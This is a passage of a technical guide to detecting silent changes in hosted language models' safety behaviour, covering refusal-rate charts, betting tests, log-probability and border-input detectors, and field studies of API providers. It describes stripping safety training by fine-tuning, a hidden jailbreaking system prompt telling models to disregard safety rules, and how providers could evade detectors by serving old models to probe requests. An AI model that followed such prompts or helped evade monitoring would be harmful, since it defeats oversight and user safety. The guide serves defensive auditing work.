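A CUSUM needs an accurate baseline because it uses the size of each deviation. The average of 14 baseline days typically differs from the true level by about 1.1 refusals. If the average is too high by that much, the wait for a false alarm in the running example drops from two years to about seven months. The same error shortens the run rule's wait less, by roughly half.

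It also needs a realistic model of the noise. A standard approximation for the average run length of a one-sided chart is

[exp(2*k*(*h* + 1.166)) − 2*k*(*h* + 1.166) − 1] / (2*k*²),

where *k* is the allowance and *h* the threshold, both in standard deviations. It assumes a normal distribution. For the chart above, it gives about 1,600 days between false alarms, more than double the true figure, because refusal counts near 90% have a longer tail on the low side. The error would be greater still at 98%. A monitor should set its threshold by simulating binomial counts, or by resampling its own baseline.

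*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows how much the noise model can matter. It takes up Xie's argument on a smaller scale, using a CUSUM to detect where a model starts making things up within a single answer. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that modelled 33 measured features as normally distributed took 41 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple detector that scores each token separately. A CUSUM with a statistic learned from data took 11 to 13, counting only the onsets it caught. The problem is much milder for a daily refusal count, because it is a single number with a well-understood distribution.

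Dependence between days causes false alarms here too. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 points gives one every 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the next. A larger spread in the readings can also trigger an alarm when the average hasn't changed. If the standard deviation doubles, the expected wait for an alarm falls from 200 points to about 15. An alarm may mean only that the endpoint has become more erratic, and someone has to look at the plot to tell whether the average has moved.

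### Testing by betting

A CUSUM will give a false alarm eventually. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a stronger guarantee. If the model hasn't changed, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever signalling, however often anyone checks it.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed. It sends each prompt to the old model and the new one, and a judge scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, converts each score into a number smaller than one half in size. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

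1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score).

This factor is the betting score for one prompt, and the product of the factors in a batch is the batch's betting score. If the two models behave identically, the factor averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy can be expected to increase the wealth. If they differ, the network learns which scores have become more or less common, and the wealth tends to grow.

The test signals when the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. This limit holds however long the game runs, so the monitor can check after every batch and stop at any time.

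Auditors may want to ignore trivial changes, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ across all permitted networks, and they divide each factor by exp(ε). If the distance is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the guarantee still holds.

### The toxicity experiments

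Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints (copies made during training) of each model and compared each one with the original model on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They repeated each Llama comparison 48 times, with the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time and needed fewer prompts for those further away.

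When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 4,000 prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied after every batch of 25, gave false alarms in 8.3% of series for two of the models. Each rate comes from only 24 repetitions, so 8.3% is two false alarms. The proof is much better evidence for the guarantee than these counts are.

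The tolerance experiments used five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation and classifying text. All five became more toxic. The most toxic had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model at two different sampling settings, the test detected all five every time. It detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's distance from the original.

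The method can miss narrow changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers, because it compares overall distributions of scores. It also needs a judge. In these experiments, random errors by the judge slowed detection but didn't reduce the number of changes the test eventually detected.

### Applying the betting test to a hosted model

When the scores are only refusal or compliance, pairs with the same outcome leave the wealth unchanged. If the old model refused and the new one complied, the wealth grows by some stake, and in the opposite case it shrinks by the same stake. For a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 86%, the best stake is about 19%, and wealth then grows by an average of 0.38% per pair. It reaches 20 after about 790 pairs, or four days of the running example. The real test would take longer because it has to estimate the best stake.

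That estimate assumes the monitor can still query the old model. A company checking its own updates can, and so can a customer if the provider keeps the previous version available under a pinned name. But when a provider silently replaces a closed model, the old one may be gone.

The monitor must then use stored answers from the baseline period, and it can use each one in only one bet. In the running example, 15 days of baseline yield 3,000 answers, enough for 15 days of testing. Reusing them would break the guarantee. If the stored answers happened to contain 90.5% refusals when the true rate was 90%, the network would learn to bet on that difference, and with enough reuse the test would signal a change when none had occurred.

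Setting a tolerance to cover such errors works badly for refusals. A tolerance of 0.01 permits a change of about one percentage point, but it also takes about 1% of the gambler's wealth on every pair, while a fall of four points adds only 0.38%. The wealth would shrink, and the test would almost never detect the fall. A smaller discount, dividing each factor by 1 + stake × tolerance, would preserve the guarantee and about half of the growth.

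A monitor could instead treat the baseline rate as known and bet on the new answers alone. It multiplies the wealth by 0.86/0.90 for each refusal and by 0.14/0.10 for each compliance. These bets are fair if the refusal rate is still 90%. If betting starts on day 16 of the running example, the wealth typically reaches 20 in about three days.

If the game starts on day 1, however, the gambler loses steadily for 15 days. By the time the model changes, the gambler's wealth is typically less than a billionth of a unit, and it takes another 15 or 16 days to reach 20. The test of Richter and colleagues would lose less, because its bets stay small while its network detects no difference. But the network trains on all the earlier data, so a long period without a change also slows its learning after one.

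Resetting the wealth to one unit whenever it falls below one solves the problem and turns the bet into a CUSUM. The totals in the CUSUM above are nearly proportional to the logarithm of this gambler's wealth, and its threshold of 13 means the wealth has grown about 140-fold since the last reset. Resetting gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a gambler who can start again as often as they like will eventually win by luck.

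Newer methods called e-detectors offer a weaker guarantee, a minimum average wait before the first false alarm (the "average run length"). *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) built two kinds of e-detector and ran them on recorded data from 405 runs of models that adjust themselves during use. It treats their thresholds only as rough reference scales because the guarantee doesn't limit how many more false alarms follow once the detector restarts.

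## Other detectors and what they catch that a runs test misses

A chart of refusals records only whether each answer was a refusal, so detecting a small change takes hundreds of answers. Other detectors look for any change in the model's output instead of tracking refusals, and the best of them detect far smaller changes for a few dollars a year or less. However, these detectors can't distinguish a weaker safety policy from a new server.

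### Log probability tracking

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt with "Hello" 30% of the time. A user who sees only the answers needs about 2,100 of them to estimate that share with a standard error of one percentage point. One request that returns log probabilities gives the share directly, apart from a little noise from the servers.

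Chauvin and colleagues built their detector on this. It sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens, depending on the provider. To compare two periods, it averages each token's log probability over the requests in each period, then averages the absolute differences between the periods over all the tokens. If a token is missing from a response, the detector fills in the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

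The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared it with a set of 100 algebra questions and with model equality testing, which compares whole answers and is described below. The table's score is the probability that an altered model looks more different from the original than an unaltered copy does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

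| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1 prices, and the 14 cents pay for one request an hour.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. Even the prompt "x" is enough, because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, which shifts its answers to unrelated prompts too. The longest prompt tested (33 tokens) raised the score by only about 0.01. The exception is LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and all three methods had trouble detecting it.

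The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 164 (23%) returned them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). A provider can also unintentionally make the method more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

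### The field study

The field study covered 189 endpoints from ten providers, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years of observation. One endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
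| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hosted model's behaviour can change even though its published weights stay the same, because the hosting company chooses the numerical precision, software and chips, and can add a system prompt.

Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the rates are more informative than the counts. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every year. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is encouraging but still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of about 0.4 a year. That result covers only models that return log probabilities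 through the API, not the ChatGPT app.

Nobody has confirmed what happened at these endpoints. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. At an endpoint on Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back.

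### Why the threshold was 12 standard deviations

Chauvin and colleagues used the permutation test in the laboratory but switched to a stricter rule in the field, which required the difference between neighbouring days to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If the noise were normally distributed, a single check would exceed that threshold about twice in 10³³ tries. Under the same assumption, a threshold of five standard deviations would have been enough to keep the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 across the study's roughly 375,000 hourly checks.

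Some of the gap between five and 12 may be caution, since the researchers had no list of true changes to calibrate against, and they don't explain how they chose 12. But there are also good reasons to distrust the textbook figure here. The log probabilities of an unchanged model depend on which chip handles the request and what else is in the batch, so they can stay at one level for hours and then shift. Neighbouring values of the statistic also share nearly all their data, because moving a pair of 24-hour windows forward by an hour adds only one new sample. The statistic therefore changes slowly, and its standard deviation over the last 100 values can understate how far it will move next week.

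The same server noise affects a refusal chart, but at 200 answers a day the randomness of the answers mostly hides it. Log probabilities don't have that randomness, so they are sensitive to tiny changes in both the model and the servers. Anyone monitoring them should set the threshold from the endpoint's own history instead of a table of the normal distribution.

The field rule is also poor at detecting slow changes because it compares neighbouring days. If a provider moves a tenth of its traffic to a new model each day, any two neighbouring days differ by only about a tenth of the full change. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would avoid this, but harmless drift would cause more alarms.

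### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper from the same group, gets close to this sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are tied as the most likely start of the answer.

A model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature determines how strongly the higher scores dominate. If the top two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature *T* is

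exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*).

Suppose a small update raises the first token's score by 0.05 relative to the second. The table shows how often the model then picks the first token if we consider only these two.

| Lead of the first token before the update | Temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 1 | 50% | 51.2% |
| 0 (tied) | 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a monitor would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. At 0.01, a few answers are enough if the prompt's top tokens are tied, but a prompt with one clearly most likely token shows nothing. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and falls to zero if they aren't.

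Rounding and server noise make exact ties common enough to find by trial and error, although scores can take so many values that ties should be almost impossible. The researchers sent each one-token prompt three times at temperature zero and kept the prompts that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. In an earlier field trial, the initial search cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

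The simplest way to use a border input is the support test. The monitor collects a reference set of answers, later collects a new set, and signals if either set contains a token that the other lacks. If an update has broken the tie, the new answers will all be the same token, while 50 reference answers will almost certainly include both. A small new sample can cause a false alarm. If the model hasn't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, but ten will be only 0.2% of the time.

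To save requests, the experiments used five border inputs with three new answers each, and replaced the yes-or-no rule with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares. If an unchanged model is exactly tied between two tokens, the distance is 0.17 when the three answers split two to one and 0.5 when they are all alike. All five inputs reach 0.5 by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, so averaging over inputs largely makes up for the small samples. On the altered open models, this version scored 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

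The field trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. A change counted if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of them changed because the host, Together AI, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026, according to its public changelog. The company disclosed this change, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name without knowing. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to a newer version on January 23, so these hosts may have done the same.

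Border inputs stop working after a change because the change breaks the ties, and the monitor then has to search for new inputs. The user must also be able to set a temperature near zero and see the first word the model produces. The method could not be used on two of the 131 endpoints because they hid their reasoning.

### Comparing whole answers

Several tests compare longer stretches of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and from the endpoint. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ, and a permutation test measures the strength of the evidence.

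In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or watermarked output. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A monitor can use the same test over time to compare an endpoint's new answers with stored ones.

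Cai and colleagues found that the test is much weaker when only some requests go to the substitute model. Its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate, when a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 20% of requests. This matters for faults like Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which affected 16% of requests in its worst hour.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. They send the API 100 prompts from real users' conversations, once each, and generate 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted local copy of the model. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then rank the API's answer among the 100 local ones. The ranks spread evenly if the models are the same, so bunched ranks show that the models differ.

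Their results are the most relevant to safety because they tested changes that make a model more harmful. They hid a jailbreaking system prompt, which tells the model to disregard its safety rules, behind two open models. The test's power, averaged over every share of affected traffic from 0% to 100%, was between 86% and 90%. It also detected fine-tuning on harmful answers within the first pass through the data. The test didn't need harmful prompts. On models compressed to 8 bits per weight, however, its averaged power was only 5% to 13%. It also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

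*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a running service that sends 800 requests for answers of a few tokens every few hours. It converts the answers into vectors and compares their distribution with a baseline. It accumulates evidence over time with e-values, the same kind of quantity as the gambler's wealth in the betting test of Richter and colleagues. In trials it detected a new model, new serving software and compressed weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

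In November 2025 the service flagged a change at almost every check of the Kimi K2 model on one host, DeepInfra, but at no check on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. Constant updates could cause these alarms, but so could a host spreading requests over dissimilar servers. The accumulated evidence may also be overstated, because every check uses the same baseline sample, and an unusual sample would bias all the later comparisons in the same direction.

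The cheapest of these tests checks relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so 50 answers to each of five such questions are enough to tell them apart. The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even for the pair that was hardest to tell apart, the average *p*-value was about 0.005. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to $0.96 for a reusable set of reference answers.

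### What a signal means

The table compares these detectors with the runs test. The cost of the runs test is based on 200 probes a day at GPT-4.1 prices, with 50 tokens per probe and 100 per answer, and excludes the cost of the judge.

| Detector | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Meaning of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs test on daily refusal rates | Text | About $100 a year | 64% chance of finding a four-point fall within 30 days | High and low refusal days are not in random order |
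| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning | The probabilities of the first token moved |
| Border inputs | Text, low temperature | $2.20 a year | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | Ties between tokens broke |
| Model equality testing | Text, reference answers | Under $1 per audit | Most compressed models, if they serve all requests | The wording of answers differs |
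| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, local copy of the model | 100 requests, plus local computing | Jailbreaking prompts, but not 8-bit compression | Answers are unusual for the local copy |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short requests per check | Compressed weights, new software | Short answers are distributed differently |
| Relay audit | Text, reference answers | Up to $0.05 per audit | Replacement by another model | Favourite options differ |

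Only the first row concerns refusals. The other detectors would signal just as readily if the model had become safer or more dangerous, or had only changed its wording.

Many of the changes these detectors find are harmless. When Stability Monitor flagged Parasail, another host, in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing signalled every time on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. Putting the space back cut the rate to 21%. Miao and colleagues changed only the model's settings, and found that an instruction to answer in lowercase made DeepSeek's model fail at least 99% of audits.

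The size of a signal is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their scores on programming problems differed. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for refusals.

One of these tests, model equality testing, can be aimed at safety because its comparison works with any measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues suggest using whether an answer passes an automatic check. If the check is whether the model refused, the statistic becomes the average, over all probes, of the squared change in each probe's refusal rate. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out. In the earlier example, half of the probes rise from 90% to 95% and half fall to 85%, which leaves the daily total flat. With 200 probes and 15 answers to each before and after the update, the squared changes give an expected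 *z* of about 2.1. But this version needs as many answers as the refusal chart, so it is no longer cheap to run.

### A cheap detector followed by a safety measurement

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a first stage and investigating more thoroughly after each alarm. For a safety monitor, the second stage is a full round of harmful probes and their harmless partners, scored by the same judge as before.

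In the running example, the monitor could collect 3,000 answers over 15 days as a baseline and then stop. A log probability check runs every hour. When the check signals, the monitor sends the 200 probes three times within a day and compares the 600 new answers with the baseline. If the refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 86%, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect the drop about 85% of the time. The daily runs test is less likely to detect it, even with two weeks of data after the change.

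The two-stage design needs far fewer answers than a daily chart, which needs 73,000 a year. At the rate in the field study, an endpoint would give an alarm about once a year, so the two-stage design would need the baseline and perhaps one round of 600 answers.

The first threshold can be much lower than 12 standard deviations, because the 600 answers that a false alarm triggers cost less than a dollar at the prices above. It shouldn't be so low that the second stage runs constantly, though, because at the 5% level 20 false alarms a year would produce one spurious fall in refusals on average. If many alarms are likely, the second stage should use a stricter level and more rounds of probes.

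The monitor should also keep the original baseline after a change that turns out to be harmless, just as a run chart keeps its frozen line. Otherwise a series of one-point falls could all go unnoticed, because a test on 600 answers can't reliably detect a fall that small.

### Changes that the first stage misses

The design depends on the cheap detector responding whenever the model's safety behaviour changes. It will probably respond to new weights or a new system prompt, since these usually alter the answers to unrelated prompts as well, but it will probably miss changes that affect only certain requests.

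If a provider loosens its safety filter for questions about weapons, the model's replies to "x" and to questions about its favourite colours stay exactly the same. They also stay the same if the provider adds a rule that sends only sensitive conversations to a different model, as OpenAI did in October 2025. In both cases the first stage detects no change, so the second never runs. A daily refusal chart that includes weapons probes might well show the change.

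The detectors in the table also miss changes that appear only in long conversations, because they all send a single message and look at the start of the reply. A provider might change how the system shortens a long conversation, or insert safety reminders after a certain number of turns, and neither would affect the first answer. The 20-turn conversations that Kirgis and colleagues used to study delusions would be a better check for such changes.

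A provider could also evade the first stage on purpose. Thousands of one-letter requests are easy to recognise, and the provider could keep an old model to answer them. Chauvin and colleagues reply that getting caught would harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This risk may deter a large company more than an obscure reseller.

Using harmful requests in the first stage is a partial remedy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public sets of such requests, in examining unofficial resellers of well-known models. The paper cautions that the test covers only the prompts used, so passing it doesn't certify the endpoint. Where log probabilities are available, a monitor could request one token for each of its 200 harmful probes every day for about $12 a year. This would catch a filter that blocks requests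 before the model answers, but not one that checks the finished answer.

The more dependable remedy is to run the second stage on a schedule as well as after an alarm. Collecting 600 answers every month adds 7,200 a year, about a tenth of what the daily chart needs, and some rounds can use long conversations. A change confined to one topic would then go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, until the next round, or longer if it is too small for a single round to detect.

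## After an alarm: finding out what changed

An alarm may reflect a real change in the model, but it can also come from a bug in the monitor's code, a change in the judge, chance, or a temporary fault on the provider's servers. Whoever runs the monitor should check their own setup first, because that takes little effort and the provider's support team will ask about it.

### Five checks, in order

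1. Check the monitoring code and error logs. This rules out an edited probe file, an incomplete round and answers cut short by a timeout. Error codes help here. Since September 2026, for example, OpenAI has returned one code when a customer's traffic rises too quickly and another when the model is overloaded.
2. Rescore stored answers from before and after the alarm with the frozen judge, in shuffled order. If the answers get the same labels as before, the judge hasn't changed. A person should also read some of the new answers, because a new style of answer can mislead a judge that is working as it always did.
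3. Repeat the probes at once and again a day later. This rules out chance and brief faults.
4. Query the control endpoint. If its refusal rate hasn't moved, a cause that affects both models, such as the monitor's network, becomes unlikely.
5. Try a second access route to the same model. If the rate has changed there too, the fault isn't confined to one route.

The monitor should analyse the repeated probes separately from the days that set off the alarm, because alarms tend to come when chance has made the rate look lower than it is. One round of 200 probes is too few, since a fall from 90% to 86% is less than two standard errors. Three rounds immediately and three the next day give 1,200 new answers. Comparing these with 3,000 baseline answers would detect this fall about 97% of the time.

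For Claude models, a second route is easy to find. AWS's *Available models* lists a service that offers the same models as Anthropic's own API, under the same names. In documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms", so new weights would be an unlikely cause if refusals became less frequent on only one route. A drop on both routes could come from new weights or from a filter that both routes use.

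The second route needs its own baseline, because the same model can behave differently on different routes even when nothing has changed. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. A monitor that only tried the second route after an alarm could easily mistake such a difference for a change. Running one round a week through the second route from the start of the series would prevent this.

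### Estimating the date

A change of unknown date could have come between any two days of the series. For each possible split, the monitor calculates how probable the observed refusals would be if the model had one constant rate before the split and another after it. If there were *r*₁ refusals and *c*₁ compliances among *n*₁ answers before the split, and *r*₂, *c*₂ and *n*₂ after it, the logarithm of this likelihood is, apart from a constant,

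*r*₁ ln(*r*₁/*n*₁) + *c*₁ ln(*c*₁/*n*₁) + *r*₂ ln(*r*₂/*n*₂) + *c*₂ ln(*c*₂/*n*₂).

The best estimate is the split with the highest value. The 26 invented days charted earlier have 25 possible splits, and these seven fit best:

| First day at the new rate | Rate before | Rate after | Likelihood relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 90.1% | 86.8% | 0.03 |
| 14 | 89.9% | 86.7% | 0.01 |
| 15 | 90.0% | 86.3% | 0.17 |
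| 16 | 90.1% | 85.9% | 1 |
| 17 | 89.8% | 85.9% | 0.31 |
| 18 | 89.5% | 86.1% | 0.02 |
| 19 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 0.02 |

The best estimate, day 16, is correct. If every date was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 93% chance that the change came on day 15, 16 or 17. The monitor should report that range, because a single date would suggest more precision than the data support.

The calculation assumes one sudden step. If the provider moved its traffic over ten days, the best split would probably fall within those ten days, and the estimated date would not correspond to any single event.

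### Allowing for the search

Comparing the rates before and after day 16 gives a *z* of 4.6. If day 16 had been chosen in advance, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one in 220,000 series. But it was chosen because the gap there was large, and in more than a third of series with no change, at least one of the 25 splits would pass an ordinary 5% test.

Multiplying the *p*-value by 25 gives about one in 9,000, so the result is still clearly significant. This correction is too strict because neighbouring splits share nearly all their data. The corrected value also still assumes that the days are independent.

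Block permutation deals with both problems. The monitor shuffles the series 9,999 times, for example in 13 blocks of two days, and each time searches all 25 splits for the best one. The *p*-value is

(1 + number of shuffled series whose best split is at least as good as the real one) / 10,000.

The comparison accounts for the choice of date because every shuffled series gets the same search as the real one. As with the runs test, the blocks must be longer than any dependence between days, so 26 days are too few if the dependence lasts a week.

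### Which behaviour moved

The total may have fallen a little on every topic or a lot on one. Suppose the 200 probes cover five topics, with 40 each. If the whole fall came from fraud requests, the refusal rate on that topic would have dropped by 20 points, from 90% to 70%. With 15 days of data before the change and 11 after, a drop that large is about eight standard errors and would be obvious.

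A fall spread evenly across the five topics is harder to recognise, because each topic would drop by only 4 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. Testing five topics calls for a stricter threshold, such as a one-sided 1% level for each, and at that level each drop would reach significance only about 35% of the time. On average, one or two of the five would do so, and the monitor might wrongly conclude that the other topics hadn't changed. Before saying that only fraud requests were affected, the monitor should test whether the fall on fraud was larger than the fall on the other topics.

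Looking for individual probes that changed is riskier. Even if the model hadn't changed, the 20 probes with the largest apparent falls would show an average drop of about 20 points by chance, because each probe's rate is based on only 15 answers before the supposed change and 11 after. That drop would disappear in new answers to the same probes.

One remedy is to use data from the odd-numbered days to pick out the suspicious probes, then measure those probes on the even-numbered days. This requires no extra testing, but the result still applies only to those requests. To find out whether the model has become more willing to help with fraud in general, the monitor needs different fraud requests. Kaplan could put newly written questions to every version of a model because the weights were available.

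If the old version of a hosted model is no longer available, newly written probes can show how the model behaves now but not whether its behaviour has changed. The monthly reserve set allows that comparison for fraud requests, because it has answers from before the change. Those requests also played no part in the alarm.

### A safety loss or fewer needless refusals

When refusals fall, the harmless partners of the harmful probes help to interpret the change. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests but just as many harmless ones, its protection has probably weakened. If only refusals of harmless requests fall, users are better off. If both fall, the model has become more permissive in general, and someone has to judge whether the gain in usefulness is worth the extra risk.

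If the refusal rate on the harmful probes falls, a person has to read the answers to check whether the model is giving harmful help. The judge may count a safe but less blunt answer as compliance.

The reader also needs answers from before the change. In the 11 days after it, the model complied 310 times. At the old rate it would have complied about 219 times, so only about 30% of the later compliances are due to the change. A random sample of 50 would include about 15 of these, and nobody could tell which ones. It is better to mix 50 compliances from each period, hide the dates, and have the reader mark which answers would really help someone do harm. Multiplying the share of marked answers by the compliance rate gives a rough rate of harmful help for each period, and comparing the two rates shows roughly how much it increased.

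### What the providers promise

Before calling a change silent, the monitor should check what the provider has promised and announced. Anthropic writes that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But this promise doesn't cover the systems around the model, and Anthropic says on the same page that if a stable model begins to behave differently, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". A step in the refusal rate for a pinned Claude model ID could therefore be real even if Anthropic has kept its promise.

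Aliases are less stable. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, its programming tool, the aliases sonnet, opus and haiku point to the latest version unless the customer pins one. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the model ID behind an alias. A monitor that uses an alias should send this request every day and store the result, which would show at once whether the alias had moved.

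According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". The page lists snapshots and aliases together, and the only name listed is the undated gpt-6-astra, so the name doesn't show when a version was fixed. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to use pinned versions and "to run evals for your applications". OpenAI promises to change the alias chat-latest regularly, and last updated it on November 24, 2026.

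Google uses the most cautious wording, stating that stable models "usually don't change". It promises two weeks' notice by email before it moves an alias ending in "latest". However, Google can also redirect a stable name to another model when it retires the original. The Gemini API changelog (Google, 2026) records that requests for gemini-3.7-flash began going to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8. Google had released the older model only eight weeks before, and the changelog has no earlier entry about the switch.

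Providers can also reroute requests to a model from a different product line. In September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them until further notice. About six weeks later, it announced that requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash from December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notices. A developer who missed the announcement would now be using the Flash model without knowing it, because the request still names gemini-2.5-pro.

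Google Cloud, which sells the same Gemini models to businesses, says in its documentation that requests for a retired model typically return an error. A retirement would therefore end the series on Google Cloud, whereas on the Gemini API it could appear as a step in the refusal rate.

### What outsiders can establish about the cause

Many causes look the same from outside. Neither the border-input method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* nor a refusal chart distinguishes between them.

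A changelog entry with a date that matches the alarm is weak evidence on its own. OpenAI published entries on 15 days in October 2026, and 25 of the 29 three-day windows in that month contain at least one entry, so most alarms would coincide with an entry by chance. The match is much stronger evidence if the entry names the monitored model and describes a change that could affect refusals.

If refusals of weapons requests fell while the model's token probabilities on neutral prompts stayed the same, a new filter or a rule for sensitive topics is more likely than new weights. This comparison isn't always possible. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature.

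Comparing two endpoints that differ in one known way would give better evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities, of which only Fable 5 has the safety classifiers. Access to Mythos 5 is restricted, but a customer with access to both could send them the same probes over time. A step in Fable 5's chart alone would suggest that the classifiers had changed. Customers can have Fable 5's refusals retried on another Claude model, but a monitor should leave that option off, or it will sometimes score the other model's answers.

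Only the provider's records can establish the cause. If the provider replies that "the weights have not changed", the cause could still be a change to the filters, the system prompt or the servers.

### Reporting the change

A useful report to a provider gives its engineers enough detail to find the requests and repeat the test:

- the model name in the request, the name returned, the access route and all the settings
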